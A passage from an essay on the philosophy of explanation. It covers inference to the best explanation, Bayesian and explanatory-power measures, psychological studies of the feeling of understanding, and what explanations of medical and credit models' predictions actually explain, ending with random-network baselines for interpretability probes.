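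They also disagree about Tyndall's claim that clean air scatters no light. The claim was false, and anyone who relied on it would have been wrong about why the sky is bright. For Strevens, this kind of mistake is fatal because it denies that the real scatterers do anything. De Regt and Gijsbers could still give some credit to the theory that contained the claim, because Rayleigh's work grew out of that theory. *Valuable Misunderstandings* describes such cases in another way, as one person's misunderstanding helping a scientific community to understand something because others correct it. On that description, the understanding belongs to the people who made the correction, and Tyndall need not have had it.

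On Ross's view, the story about the sea has slightly more merit than it does on the others. A child who hears it may gain two true beliefs, that the light of the sky comes from the Sun and that something has redirected it on its way to her eye. But Ross also suspects that a false belief can keep a person from reaching a true one. A child who thinks the blue comes from the water has less reason to wonder whether it comes from the air.

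## Does a good explanation deserve more belief?

In 1871 Rayleigh believed that the air contained fine particles, mainly because they would explain the colour and polarization of skylight, but he could not say what they consisted of. In 1965 the philosopher Gilbert Harman gave the name "inference to the best explanation" to this kind of reasoning, in which a person concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other would. Doctors and detectives reason like this every day, and so did Lipton when he blamed Rex for the torn teddy bear. But Rayleigh was only partly right, since most of the scatterers turned out to be molecules of the air itself. The quality of an explanation may be evidence that it is true, or it may only make people want it to be true.

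### The loveliest and the likeliest

Lipton noticed that the "best" explanation can mean two things. The likeliest explanation is the one most probable given the evidence. The loveliest is the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. Opium very likely sends people to sleep because of its sleep-inducing power, but that explanation provides almost no understanding. A conspiracy theory can be very unlikely and still be lovely, because a single hidden plot would make sense of dozens of odd events.

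If "best" means "likeliest", inference to the best explanation is safe but unhelpful, because it amounts to believing the most probable hypothesis and gives no method for finding it. Lipton therefore wanted loveliness to be a guide to likeliness. He knew this needed a defence, and gave the name "Voltaire's objection" to the question of why we should expect to live in the loveliest of all possible worlds. Elliott (2021), in *Inference to the best explanation and the new size elitism*, finds that philosophers often argue that virtues such as simplicity should guide the choice of a theory, without arguing that they should do so *because* they indicate which theory would explain best.

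The word "likeliest" can also mislead, because statisticians use "likelihood" for something else. The likelihood of a hypothesis h is P(e|h), the probability of the evidence e if h is true. Lipton's likeliness is closer to P(h|e), the probability of h given the evidence, which statisticians call the posterior probability. Bayes's theorem connects the two:

P(h|e) = P(e|h) × P(h) / P(e)

Here P(h) is the prior probability, the probability of h before the evidence came in. A hypothesis can have a high likelihood and a low posterior probability if it was improbable to begin with. Loveliness does not appear in the formula, so anyone who thinks it matters has to say how it affects the probabilities.

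### A measure of explanatory power

Schupbach and Sprenger (2011), in *The Logic of Explanatory Power*, put a number on one part of what makes an explanation good. They start from the idea that a powerful explanation makes a surprising fact less surprising. A geologist, for instance, accepts a prehistoric earthquake as an explanation of deformed layers of rock to the extent that the earthquake would make just those deformations less surprising. Their measure is

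power = [P(h|e) − P(h|not-e)] / [P(h|e) + P(h|not-e)]

It runs from −1, when h rules e out, to 1, when h guarantees e. It is 0 when h does not change the probability of e.

Suppose 1 percent of the patients at a clinic have a certain infection. Of the infected patients, 99 percent have a rash, compared with 10 percent of the others. Among 10,000 patients, 100 have the infection, and 99 of them have a rash, while 990 of the other 9,900 also have one. That makes 1,089 patients with a rash and 8,911 without.

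1. The probability of infection given a rash is 99/1,089, or about 0.0909.
2. The probability of infection given no rash is 1/8,911, or about 0.0001.
3. The power of the infection to explain the rash is therefore (0.0909 − 0.0001) / (0.0909 + 0.0001), or about 0.998.

The infection explains the rash almost as well as anything could, but a patient with a rash has only about a 9 percent chance of being infected. Now suppose 10 percent of the patients have an allergy that causes a rash in 60 percent of cases, and nobody has both conditions.

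| Explanation of the rash | P(h) | P(e given h) | Power | P(h given e) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infection | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.09 |
| Allergy | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.85 | 0.55 |

The allergy has less explanatory power than the infection but is about six times as probable. A doctor who always chose the most powerful explanation would misdiagnose most of these patients.

The reason is that power leaves out the prior probability when we compare explanations of the same fact. By Bayes's theorem,

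P(h|e) / P(h|not-e) = [P(e|h) / P(not-e|h)] / [P(e) / P(not-e)]

The measure increases with the ratio on the left. The second bracket on the right is the same for every hypothesis about the rash, so the measure ranks the hypotheses by their likelihoods.

Schupbach and Sprenger set out seven conditions that a measure of explanatory power should meet and proved that only this formula meets them all. One condition is that adding an irrelevant hypothesis to an explanation must not change its power. Another is that a hypothesis's power to explain e must be equal in size and opposite in sign to its power to explain not-e. They admit that intuition does not conclusively support one of the other conditions, which concerns prior probabilities in a special case.

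I. J. Good proposed an earlier measure, the logarithm of P(e|h)/P(e). Schupbach and Sprenger object that on his measure, Einstein's molecular theory explains the jittering of particles in a liquid exactly as well as it explains the jittering together with the mating season of the American green tree frog. On their measure, adding an irrelevant fact weakens a good explanation. If the doctor tosses a coin and we add the fact that it landed heads to the evidence of the rash, the infection's explanatory power drops from 0.998 to about 0.89, while its posterior probability stays at 9 percent.

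Schupbach and Sprenger's measure of explanatory power cannot measure loveliness, because it gives the top score of 1 to any hypothesis that guarantees the evidence. The hypothesis that opium has a sleep-inducing power presumably guarantees that opium sends people to sleep, but it is not a lovely explanation. They claim to capture only one sense of explanatory power, and only for hypotheses that already count as potential explanations. They also leave open whether explanatory power is a reason to believe a hypothesis.

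### Van Fraassen's objections

Van Fraassen thinks that explaining well does not make a theory more worthy of belief. In *Empiricism and Scientific Methodology*, he holds that a theory's agreement with what people can observe concerns its relation to the world, whereas its elegance, simplicity and explanatory power, as far as they go beyond that agreement, concern its use to people. He calls these virtues pragmatic, meaning that they are reasons to work with a theory but not to think it true. A theory that answers more of the questions we care about is not more likely to be true for that reason. He also finds it absurd to suppose that the world is more likely to be simple than complicated.

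He still advises scientists to look for explanations, because the search often leads to theories that fit more observations. Physicists who looked for an atomic structure that would explain the atom's spectrum ended up with much better predictions. But explanation is optional, unlike consistency. Newton published his theory of gravity while openly declining to say what caused gravity, but he could hardly have published a theory that contradicted itself.

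Van Fraassen's best-known objection, from 1989, is that the best explanation may be the best of a bad lot. People can compare only the explanations somebody has thought of, and all of these may be false. Before Tyndall's experiments, for example, a physicist could explain the blue sky by Newton's condensing vapours, Clausius's bubbles or several other ideas, all of which were wrong.

Defenders of inference to the best explanation usually reply that the best explanation must also be good enough. This condition would have excluded the bubble explanation, which gave the wrong angle for the strongest polarization. But before anybody knew that skylight was polarized, Newton's theory had no such visible fault. The condition is useful because it protects people from explanations they can see are bad, but it doesn't address van Fraassen's worry.

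Van Fraassen also objects that an explanation adds information to the fact it explains, and adding information to a statement cannot make it more probable. For example, "the patient has a rash because of an infection" can't be more probable than "the patient has a rash". McCain and Poston (2024), in *Explanatory Reasoning and Informativeness*, answer this objection by comparing it with a sceptical argument. Another possible reply is that the objection limits how probable an explanation can become but doesn't prevent evidence from supporting it. In this example, the rash raises the probability of an infection from 1 percent to 9 percent.

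He also attacked the idea that a good explanation earns a bonus. Suppose that a doctor first updates the probability of infection by Bayes's theorem and then raises it again because the infection explains the rash so well. If she sees a rash, she will end up at 20 percent rather than 9. A bookmaker who knows her rule can exploit it:

1. Today he buys a ticket from her for £9, which pays £100 if the patient is infected. They agree to cancel the deal if there is no rash.
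2. If there is a rash, he sells the ticket back to her for £20, which she now thinks is a fair price.
3. She has lost £11, whether or not the patient is infected.

By adding a small bet on the rash itself, at odds she considers fair, he can make sure she also loses if there is no rash. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. This is a good argument against a doctor who commits to this rule in advance, though one may doubt whether losing money this way shows that a belief is unreasonable.

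Lipton can avoid the argument because he didn't propose a bonus. He suggested that people who cannot calculate probabilities use loveliness to estimate the figures that go into Bayes's theorem. Marc Lange, in *Putting explanation back into "inference to the best explanation"*, argues against this common way of reconciling inference to the best explanation with Bayes's theorem. A drawback of Lipton's approach is that loveliness gives no independent reason for belief if it only helps people estimate numbers they could in principle obtain in other ways.

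### Roche and Sober's argument

Roche and Sober, in *Explanatoriness is evidentially irrelevant*, argue that it has none. Let X be the statement that h would explain e if both were true. Their claim is that once we know e, learning X should not change our confidence in h:

P(h | e and X) = P(h | e)

In other words, e screens off X from h, as air pressure screens off the barometer's reading from the storm.

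Their example is smoking. Suppose that researchers look at many people who developed lung cancer after the age of 50 and find that 80 percent of them had smoked heavily. (The figure is only for illustration.) Joe, who was not in the sample, develops lung cancer at 60, so we should be about 80 percent confident that he was a heavy smoker. If somebody then points out that heavy smoking would explain his cancer, that gives us no reason to be more confident. The statistician R. A. Fisher suggested that a gene might cause both the craving for cigarettes and the cancer. If he had been right, Joe's smoking would not have explained his cancer, but given the same data we should still have been about 80 percent confident that he smoked heavily.

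Roche and Sober allow that evidence can decide between Fisher's hypothesis and the usual one. If smoking causes cancer, fewer people will get cancer when people stop smoking, but stopping will make no difference if the gene causes both smoking and cancer. Their point is that we should choose between the hypotheses based on data like these, not on which one would explain more.

They also argue more generally that explanation and evidence should be kept apart, because if one fact is evidence for another, the second is also evidence for the first, whereas explanation runs in only one direction, as with the flagpole and its shadow. They also deny that loveliness can affect belief through the prior probabilities. A prior is usually the posterior from earlier evidence, so the same argument applies to it. Before any evidence has come in, nobody can tell how much a hypothesis will explain. "Joe was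 a heavy smoker" explains a good deal if he later gets lung cancer and much less if he does not.

Kevin McCain and Ted Poston pointed out that the example suits Roche and Sober's claim unusually well, because researchers can count how many cancer patients smoked, but nobody can count how many universes obey Newton's law of gravity. They also argued that the discovery that general relativity explains an oddity in Mercury's orbit made the theory more probable. Roche and Sober reply in *Explanatoriness and evidence* (2014) that someone who already knows that a theory implies an observation has taken this into account when she works out P(h|e). If she later learns that the theory would also *explain* the observation, she should not raise the probability again.

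That is correct for an ideal reasoner, who sees every logical consequence of a theory at once. But astronomers had known about Mercury's orbit for decades by 1915, and what they learned that year, from Einstein's calculation, was that his theory gave the right figure. Roche and Sober accept that real people may reasonably become more confident from learning something like this. They attribute the added confidence to the logical connection between theory and observation, not to the explanation.

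McCain and Poston also argued that an explanation can make a belief more stable. Their example is an urn of 1,000 imaginary "x-spheres". Sally knows that x-spheres explode unless there are equal numbers of blue and red ones, but Tom does not. After seeing five blue and five red spheres drawn at random, both put the probability that the next will be blue at 0.5. The next ten are all blue. If Tom began by treating every mixture as equally likely, he should now put the probability of blue at about 0.73. Sally stays at 0.5, because the spheres have not exploded.

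Roche and Sober say that Sally's confidence is stable because of what she knows about unequal numbers, and that having an explanation adds nothing. McCain and Poston reply in *The Evidential Impact of Explanatory Considerations* that, on a causal view of explanation, knowing this is having an explanation. They think Roche and Sober have shown only that nobody should count the same fact twice.

This reply is convincing about Sally, but it also removes much of the appeal of inference to the best explanation. If her explanation supports her belief through what it implies about the numbers of spheres, then a less lovely explanation with the same implications would support it equally well. Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, however, maintains that explanatoriness has a special role in supporting hypotheses and that Roche and Sober's argument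 does not rule this out.

### Ruling out the alternatives

Woodward (2025), in *The Place of Explanation in Scientific Inquiry*, thinks that explanation is one of the aims of science, but that how good an explanation would be if it were true is no reason to believe it. He compares explanations with predictions, such as earthquake forecasts. A method that could forecast earthquakes a year ahead would be enormously valuable if it was accurate, but that is no reason to think it is accurate. Likewise, if a hypothesis would explain a great deal were it true, that is a reason to investigate it but not to believe it.

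In place of inference to the best explanation he recommends inference to the *only* explanation, following the philosopher Alexander Bird:

1. The fact has some explanation.
2. These hypotheses are the only potential explanations of it.
3. Evidence and accepted theory rule out all of them except one.
4. So the remaining hypothesis explains the fact.

For example, physicists accepted that invisible molecules make particles jitter in a liquid after experiments had ruled out currents and other visible causes. Woodward reads a passage of Darwin's in the same way. Darwin argued that organs without any function refute the theory of divine creation, so he rejected the main rival to his theory because he thought it was false, not because it was less satisfying. He did so even though he also wrote that a false theory would hardly explain so many facts so satisfactorily, which sounds like an appeal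 to loveliness.

Woodward has a good argument against believing a hypothesis because it is simpler. Suppose that A and B occur together, and that B cannot cause A. Either A causes B, or something else causes both. The hypothesis that A causes B is simpler, because it has one causal connection instead of two and no additional cause. But no competent scientist would accept it for that reason. She would look for a common cause, or run an experiment that could rule one out. The simpler hypothesis is true for smoking and cancer, but false for the barometer and the storm, which have a common cause.

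He also denies that the simpler hypothesis would be the better explanation. On his account, explaining something means saying what it depends on and how it would have differed if those things had been different. If storms depend on air pressure, an explanation that cites the pressure lacks nothing, and it makes no sense to complain that the barometer would have explained the storm more simply.

The weak point of Woodward's method is the second premise, because a list of potential explanations may be incomplete, which is the bad lot problem again. He answers that scientists can often exclude whole classes of alternatives without listing their members. In a randomized experiment, researchers assign treatment at random, so it is very unlikely that some other cause, known or unknown, accounts for a large difference between the groups. Similarly, physicists have described a wide range of possible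 theories of gravity using a few measurable quantities, so a single test can eliminate many of them.

In everyday cases like Lipton's, people dismiss an alternative because they judge it improbable, so they still rely on the prior probabilities that Woodward's method was meant to make less important. Lipton did not run an experiment on Rex, and he probably had no evidence against a burglar with a grudge against teddy bears. He could ignore the burglar because such burglars are extremely rare.

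### The feeling of understanding

People usually accept an explanation when it feels right, and few calculate a posterior probability or list the alternatives first. Trout (2002) argues in *Scientific Explanation and the Sense of Understanding* that this feeling is a poor guide to truth. The physician Galen presumably had it when he blamed a patient's melancholy on black bile, and alchemists had it too. Trout traces the feeling partly to two well-documented biases, overconfidence and hindsight. The feeling is also pleasant and relieves the discomfort of not knowing, so people tend to stop looking for an explanation once they feel it.

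Trout grants that the feeling sometimes accompanies excellent explanations. In 1913 the physicist Jean Perrin described his wonder at how closely measurements of molecular quantities from very different phenomena agreed. The agreement between independent methods, rather than his wonder, justified his confidence.

Finding an explanation satisfying is evidence that it is true if people feel this way more often about true explanations than about false ones. The same test applies to convincing stories about an outcome. Even a small difference would make the feeling some evidence, though weak, so a list of satisfying errors cannot prove that it is worthless. The history of science does not show how large the difference is, partly because historians tend to remember spectacular mistakes and successes.

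Experiments give a better idea of when the feeling of understanding misleads. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people to rate on a seven-point scale how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, locks and flush toilets. The participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. In the first study, with 16 graduate students, the ratings fell clearly after the students tried to explain the devices. Later studies with other groups found the same.

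Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. It was strong for devices and for natural phenomena such as the tides, much weaker for facts such as the capitals of countries, and absent or nearly absent for procedures such as baking biscuits. So people seem to judge fairly well whether they know *that* something is so, but much less well whether they understand *why* or *how*. This may be because people who try to remember a capital soon find out whether they can, while people who see a zip work can mistake that for knowing how it works.

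These participants overrated explanations that they did not have, whereas Tania Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, studied how people choose between explanations they are given. Her participants read about an alien with two symptoms, which could be caused by one disease or by two separate diseases. When they knew nothing about how common the diseases were, people strongly preferred the single disease. When she told them the frequencies, they took these into account, but most chose the pair of diseases only when it was considerably more probable. Some who chose an improbable single disease later overestimated how common it was. People set aside their preference for the single disease when the information about probability was unambiguous.

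The preference for a single cause can mislead. Suppose that 1 alien in 100 has the single disease, while 1 in 5 has each of the other two diseases, independently. Then 1 in 25 has both of the other two, so the pair is four times as common as the single disease. Someone who insists on one cause will be wrong about most aliens with both symptoms.

Deena Weisberg and colleagues (2008), in *The seductive allure of neuroscience explanations*, tested whether irrelevant information can make an explanation more satisfying. Participants read about findings from psychology, such as that people who know something tend to overestimate how many others know it. Each finding came with either a good explanation or a circular one that restated it. Half of the explanations also mentioned brain scans or brain areas, which added nothing to the logic. Participants rated how satisfying they found the explanation,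 from −3 to +3.

The 81 participants without training in neuroscience rated the circular explanations −0.73 on average without the brain information and 0.16 with it. Their average ratings of the good explanations barely changed, from 0.86 to 0.90, so the information mostly helped the circular ones. A group of 22 students on a neuroscience course also found explanations more satisfying with the information. A group of 48 experts did not, and they liked the good explanations less when these included irrelevant neuroscience.

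The finding that superfluous neuroscience in the text makes an explanation more appealing has held up better than the related claim that brain images make scientific claims more convincing. Fernandez-Duque and colleagues (2015) again found the effect of the text, and found that adding a brain image made no further difference. Michael and colleagues (2013) tested the claim about images in ten experiments with almost 2,000 participants and found little or no effect. Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor (2016) found that people also preferred explanations in other sciences that contained irrelevant information from a more basic science, such as chemistry in an explanation of something biological.

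### When it pays to prefer a good explanation

The quality of an explanation can still be a useful rule of thumb for how much to believe it, even if the rule sometimes fails, provided that it works in the situations people usually face and they have no better information.

A preference for single causes often meets this standard. If each of Lombrozo's three diseases independently affected 1 alien in 10, the single disease would be ten times as common as the pair. Two independent events are always less probable together than either is alone, so a single cause is a sensible first guess for someone who doesn't know how common the causes are. Participants go wrong when they keep that guess after learning the frequencies, though even then most of them take some account of the frequencies.

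Explanatory power can be useful in the same way. It ranks explanations of a fact by their likelihoods, so the most powerful explanation is also the most probable if all the explanations were equally probable beforehand. At the clinic, the allergy was ten times as common as the infection. If 5 percent of patients had each condition, the infection would be the more probable explanation as well as the more powerful one. The philosopher Igor Douven (2013) has defended giving good explanations extra probability, which van Fraassen attacked. In Douven's computer simulations of coin tosses, a rule that gave extra probability to the best explanation often assigned a high probability to the true hypothesis sooner than Bayes's theorem did. That speed may be worth some risk to a doctor who has to act quickly, provided nobody is offering bets that exploit the rule.

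Trying to write out an explanation can also test whether a person understands something. Rozenblit and Keil's participants became more realistic about how much they understood only after they had tried to write one. It is then worth looking for a rival explanation, because experiments have shown that explaining a single outcome makes people more confident of it, whether or not it happened.

Even the preference for explanations that mention neuroscience may have a sensible origin. In ordinary conversation, a person who can name the parts of a mechanism has usually learned something about it, and lower-level details often do explain higher-level events, as molecules explain the colour of the sky. Such details are a fair sign of knowledge as long as they are hard to produce without it. In Weisberg's experiment, however, the researchers could add a sentence about the frontal lobes to any explanation,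 so the sentence was not evidence that the explanation was good.

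## When a model predicts something, what does an explanation of the prediction explain?

A hospital's computer model flags a patient as at high risk of a serious illness, and her doctor asks why. The model is a program trained on earlier patients' records to turn a new patient's data into a score, and it flags patients whose scores are high enough. If the calculation involves millions of numbers, the model is probably an opaque system, meaning that in practice nobody can follow how it gets from the data to the score.

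The doctor's question may be about any of three statements:

- This patient is ill (the fact predicted).
- The model flagged this patient (the output).
- The model tends to flag patients of a certain kind (its general behaviour).

When a model flags a sick patient, her illness, the flag and the model's weighting of the evidence need different explanations. An infection may explain why she is ill, and an abnormal blood count in her record may explain why the model flagged her. The records the model learned from may explain why it gives so much weight to blood counts.

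A correct explanation of a model's output may not explain the illness it predicts. Suppose the model has learned that patients are more often ill when a doctor has ordered a certain test. The order then explains a patient's high score, but it doesn't explain the illness, just as a falling barometer doesn't explain a storm. Cancelling the order would lower the score without making the patient any less ill.

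Researchers call an explanation of a single output local and an explanation of a model's general behaviour global. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) note that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble separating causes inside a model from causes in the world. In their example, a customer whose bank has refused her a loan may ask why the system refused her credit or why she is not creditworthy. "You would have been approved with an income above $3,000" answers the first question. It may not answer the second, because the model may use income only as a rough sign of whether people repay. The system may also contain rules and blacklists outside the model, and one of these could be the reason for the refusal, whatever her score was.

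One output can also have several correct explanations. Martens and colleagues imagine a bank that tells a woman it would have approved her loan if she had earned more, been in her job longer and asked to borrow less. This is true, but the bank leaves out the explanation she would most want to know, which is that it would also have approved the loan if she had been a man.

### From the score to the illness

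The question "Why is this patient at high risk?" makes it easy to mistake an explanation of the model's output for an explanation of the fact it predicts. A doctor sees a high score and asks what produced it. The answer lists the patient's age, her smoking and an abnormal blood test, and the doctor takes these as the reasons the patient is ill.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients are ill, and the model flags 80 percent of the ill patients and 10 percent of the healthy ones. It then flags 40 ill patients and 95 healthy ones, so about 70 percent of its flags are wrong.

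| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

Of the 135 flagged patients, 95 are healthy. If the doctor asks why each flagged patient is ill, the question has a false presupposition about 70 percent of the time, and in those cases there is no illness to explain. The patient's age, smoking and blood test result may all be real, just as the gold on Christoph Müller's tooth was real. Asking why the model flagged each patient avoids this problem, because the model did flag all 135. The 10 ill patients whom the model missed get no explanation, although their illness is real.

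"This patient is at high risk" is a separate statement, and it can be true of a healthy person. About 30 percent of flagged patients are ill, compared with 5 percent of all patients, so the flagged group has about six times the usual rate of illness. A doctor can reasonably ask what puts the patient in this group. The answer explains why illness was more likely than usual, but she still needs a test to find out whether there is an illness to explain. If the model predicts that a patient will fall ill next year, no test can yet show whether the prediction is true, and the doctor can ask only about the risk and the output.

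In an invented example from Martens and colleagues, a judge uses a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The system predicts a low risk, and the explanation lists his unstable employment, lack of community support and criminal record as the most important features. The judge throws out a plea agreement because of the explanation, mistaking the features that influenced the prediction for reasons to expect a crime.

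### Knowing that someone is ill without knowing why

Aristotle held that people can establish a fact before they can explain it. Eelink, Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025) recall his example of the planets in *How Artificial Intelligence Leads to Knowledge Why*. Heavenly bodies that do not twinkle are near; the planets do not twinkle; therefore the planets are near. For Aristotle, this argument gives knowledge *that* the planets are near but does not explain why they are. It goes from effect to cause, since the planets' nearness explains why they do not twinkle. A model that infers an illness from its signs could give a doctor the same kind of knowledge.

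The philosopher Alex John London (2019) argued that doctors often use treatments before anybody has a good account of how they work. Doctors prescribed aspirin and lithium this way for decades, and they were right to do so because they had evidence that the drugs helped. London concluded that doctors should care more about careful tests of a model's accuracy than about explanations of its outputs. Juan Durán and Karin Jongsma (2021) defended a similar view, computational reliabilism, which holds that a person is justified in believing an output if a reliable process produced it. She can have good evidence of reliability without seeing inside the model, including tests of the software, checks that small changes do not upset the results, the model's past successes and failures, and expert judgement. Durán and Jongsma add that a justified belief in the output does not settle what the doctor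 ought to do.

This seems right, but the process has to be reliable about the claim in question. The model in the table has a respectable record, but a doctor can know from its flag alone only that a patient's risk is well above average, not that the patient is ill, since most flagged patients are healthy. She has better grounds for believing that an unflagged patient is healthy, because 98.8 percent of unflagged patients are, though so are 95 percent of all patients.

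A model that predicts well in one place may also predict less well in another. Suppose a clinic uses the model where only 10 patients in 1,000 are ill. Even if it flags the same percentages of ill and healthy patients as before, it will flag 8 ill people and 99 healthy ones, so only about 7 percent of its flags will be correct. Those percentages may change too. John Zech and colleagues (2018) studied neural networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays, and in three of five comparisons the networks did significantly worse on images from outside hospitals. The networks could also identify an image's hospital system very accurately, so their predictions could draw on the hospital's usual rate of pneumonia.

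The new hospital should test the model again, as defenders of reliability can reply, but somebody has to know which changes call for a new test. An explanation of the model's general behaviour can help identify them. If doctors know that the scores depend partly on marks left by one hospital's scanner, they can tell, before any patient is harmed, that replacing the scanner is likely to make the scores less reliable.

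### Who answers for an opaque result?

Scientists also have to trust each other's results, and the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen thinks that opaque models undermine this trust. If a researcher uses such a model to classify a large dataset, nobody can describe the basis of a particular classification. Koskinen concludes that the researcher cannot take informed responsibility for how the model classifies the data, and that other scientists have no rational grounds for trusting the results. Nor can they trust the model instead of the researcher, because a model cannot take responsibility.

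Peters (2024) replies to her in *Living with Uncertainty* that this standard would rule out trust in human scientists too. He imagines a neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease from a brain scan. She points to amyloid plaques in a particular region and says that she has trained on thousands of scans and that her earlier classifications have been highly accurate. Nobody can observe everything that went on in her mind, and irrelevant features of the scan may have influenced her without her knowledge. Peters thinks that she has still given strong reasons for her diagnosis, and that an opaque model with a suitable explanation could in principle offer the same sort of reasons.

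Peters thinks a model needs more than a good record. Developers must also have experts validate it, design it with scientists, keep monitoring it, and provide explanations that are sufficiently faithful to how it works. They can test these explanations by hiding the features they highlight to see whether the model's performance falls, or by checking whether different methods highlight the same features. No single method is foolproof, but Peters thinks that several together can justify confidence, and that trust comes in degrees.

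Koskinen accepts that developers may be morally or legally responsible for a tool even if they cannot take informed responsibility for its classifications. Peters answers that developers choose the training data, test the model and retrain it, so they are also responsible for how well it tracks the truth.

His comparison with human minds is a good argument against requiring full transparency, but the neuroradiologist's three reasons differ in kind. Her training and record are reasons to believe the diagnosis, and a model can have both. The plaques are part of the disease itself, and a colleague can look at them and judge whether they support the diagnosis. A coloured overlay on the same region shows only that the model's output depends on something there. It becomes the same kind of reason as the plaques once a doctor recognizes what is in the region and knows how it relates to the disease.

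### What happens if somebody intervenes?

A doctor usually wants to know what is wrong in order to do something about it. Eelink and colleagues argue that predicting the effects of an intervention requires knowledge why, and they illustrate their theory with a wet road. A sensor switches a sprinkler on when the weather is sunny, and it rains when the weather is cloudy. Rain and the sprinkler both make the road wet, and a wet road is slippery. Someone who learns that the road is slippery can infer that it is wet, but the wetness explains the slipperiness. They therefore use one symbol for inference and another for explanation:

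slippery ⊢ wet

wet ⇒ slippery

Their "causal system" consists of causal rules like the second line, premises that need no explanation within the field, and observations. Whether it is cloudy is such a premise, because explaining the clouds belongs to meteorology. This resembles Lipton's point that people can use one fact to explain another without being able to explain the first, although Aristotle himself also required insight into the essences of things.

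Now suppose somebody switches the sprinkler on by hand on a cloudy day. A model that has learned only which events go together would infer from the running sprinkler that the sun is shining. With the causal rules, we can work out that the person has overridden the sensor and the weather has not changed. Eelink and colleagues conclude that probabilities alone represent only knowledge that something is the case.

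Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) described a model that had learned to predict a lower risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma than for other pneumonia patients. Patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. Their low risk score was therefore correct as a forecast of survival under the usual treatment. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have taken away the care that kept those patients alive.

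The claim that interventions require knowing why is plausible only if very little knowledge can count as knowing why. A doctor who has read the results of a randomized trial can predict that aspirin will relieve a headache without knowing how it does so. She needs to know only that aspirin causes the relief. This also weakens London's comparison between drugs and models, because drug trials test an intervention, while a model's record of correct flags tests only its predictions. Such a record may justify the belief that a patient is ill, but it gives no reason to think that changing one of the model's inputs would make the patient better.

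Eelink and colleagues discuss Bayesian networks and causal models, which represent how variables depend on one another. A predictor trained only to find correlations may contain no such causal knowledge, and explaining its output cannot add any that is missing.

### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

An explanation can help a doctor spot false alarms if it is less convincing when the model is wrong. Suppose she finds the explanation convincing for 90 percent of the correct flags in the table and 60 percent of the false ones. She will then believe 36 of the 40 correct flags and 57 of the 95 false ones, so 39 percent of the patients she believes to be ill will be ill. That is better than the 30 percent among all flagged patients, but most of the flags she believes will still be false.

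Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians in practice. They gave 457 American clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. On their own, the clinicians were right 73 percent of the time. A model's predictions raised this by 2.9 percentage points, and predictions with explanations, which were images showing the parts of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model, raised it by 4.4.

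Jabbour and colleagues also showed the clinicians predictions from deliberately biased models, such as one that tended to diagnose pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 points without explanations and by 9.1 points with them. The difference of about 2 points was not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no good evidence that the explanations protected clinicians from the biased models, though it does not rule out a modest benefit.

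Other experiments suggest that explanations can make people worse at dealing with a model's mistakes. Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) asked people to estimate the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Those who could see how the model calculated its estimates were less able to correct its large mistakes, perhaps because they had too much information. Sunnie Kim and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people answers from a language model. People relied more on answers that came with explanations, whether the answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or the explanations contained inconsistencies.

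Explanations do seem to help when checking them is much easier than solving the problem. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) had people solve mazes with the help of a system that was sometimes wrong. In hard mazes, people who saw an explanation were less likely to accept a wrong answer, because they could follow the suggested route and see whether it ran into a wall. In easier mazes, the explanations made no clear difference. A doctor looking at an overlay on an X-ray has no comparable check. She can see which region the model relied on, but not whether the patient has pneumonia.

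Martens and colleagues also warn that a convincing explanation can give people an illusion of understanding the model, which hindsight bias may make worse.

### Finding structure in a random network

In all these cases the model had learned something, even if it was the wrong thing, but researchers can also obtain explanations of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested a great many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each test has a 5 percent chance of a false positive, 1,000 tests will produce about 50 on average.

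*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses the term "dead salmon" for any case in which a full analysis of a system produces an explanation even though the system is known to contain no relevant mechanism. The systems are neural networks, which pass an input through layers of simple units. Numbers called weights determine how strongly the units affect each other. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them.

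Researchers often look for information inside a network with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to predict something from the activity of one layer. If a probe can tell from this activity whether a film review is positive, people may conclude that the network has learned to represent sentiment. The paper recommends comparing the result with random networks:

1. Train a probe on the network and record its accuracy.
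2. Give a copy of the network random weights, train a new probe on it, and record the accuracy again.
3. Repeat the second step *B* times, and count the number *k* of random networks on which the probe does at least as well as it did on the trained one.
4. Calculate *p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1).

A small *p* means that random networks rarely do as well. With 20 random networks, the smallest possible *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, so even a test this small can reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

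The paper reports three such tests, each with 100 random networks. For film reviews, probes on every layer of BERT, a widely used language model, did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random versions. For parts of speech, such as noun and verb, only probes on the middle layers did significantly better than those on the random versions. The third test examined whether a model called Pythia-160m represents where places are on the map. Probes could recover much of this from the model's initial representation of the place names, but they did clearly better on the trained model's later layers than on random ones, so the model had learned something more.

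Despite these results, the random networks may still have contained information about the reviews. A review containing the word "awful" is probably negative, and random layers can pass on such clues. The probe finds something real, but the clue comes from the text and not from anything the network has learned. In this respect the case is closer to the boy's tooth than to the salmon, whose brain contained nothing to find.

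### When the comparison is with something random

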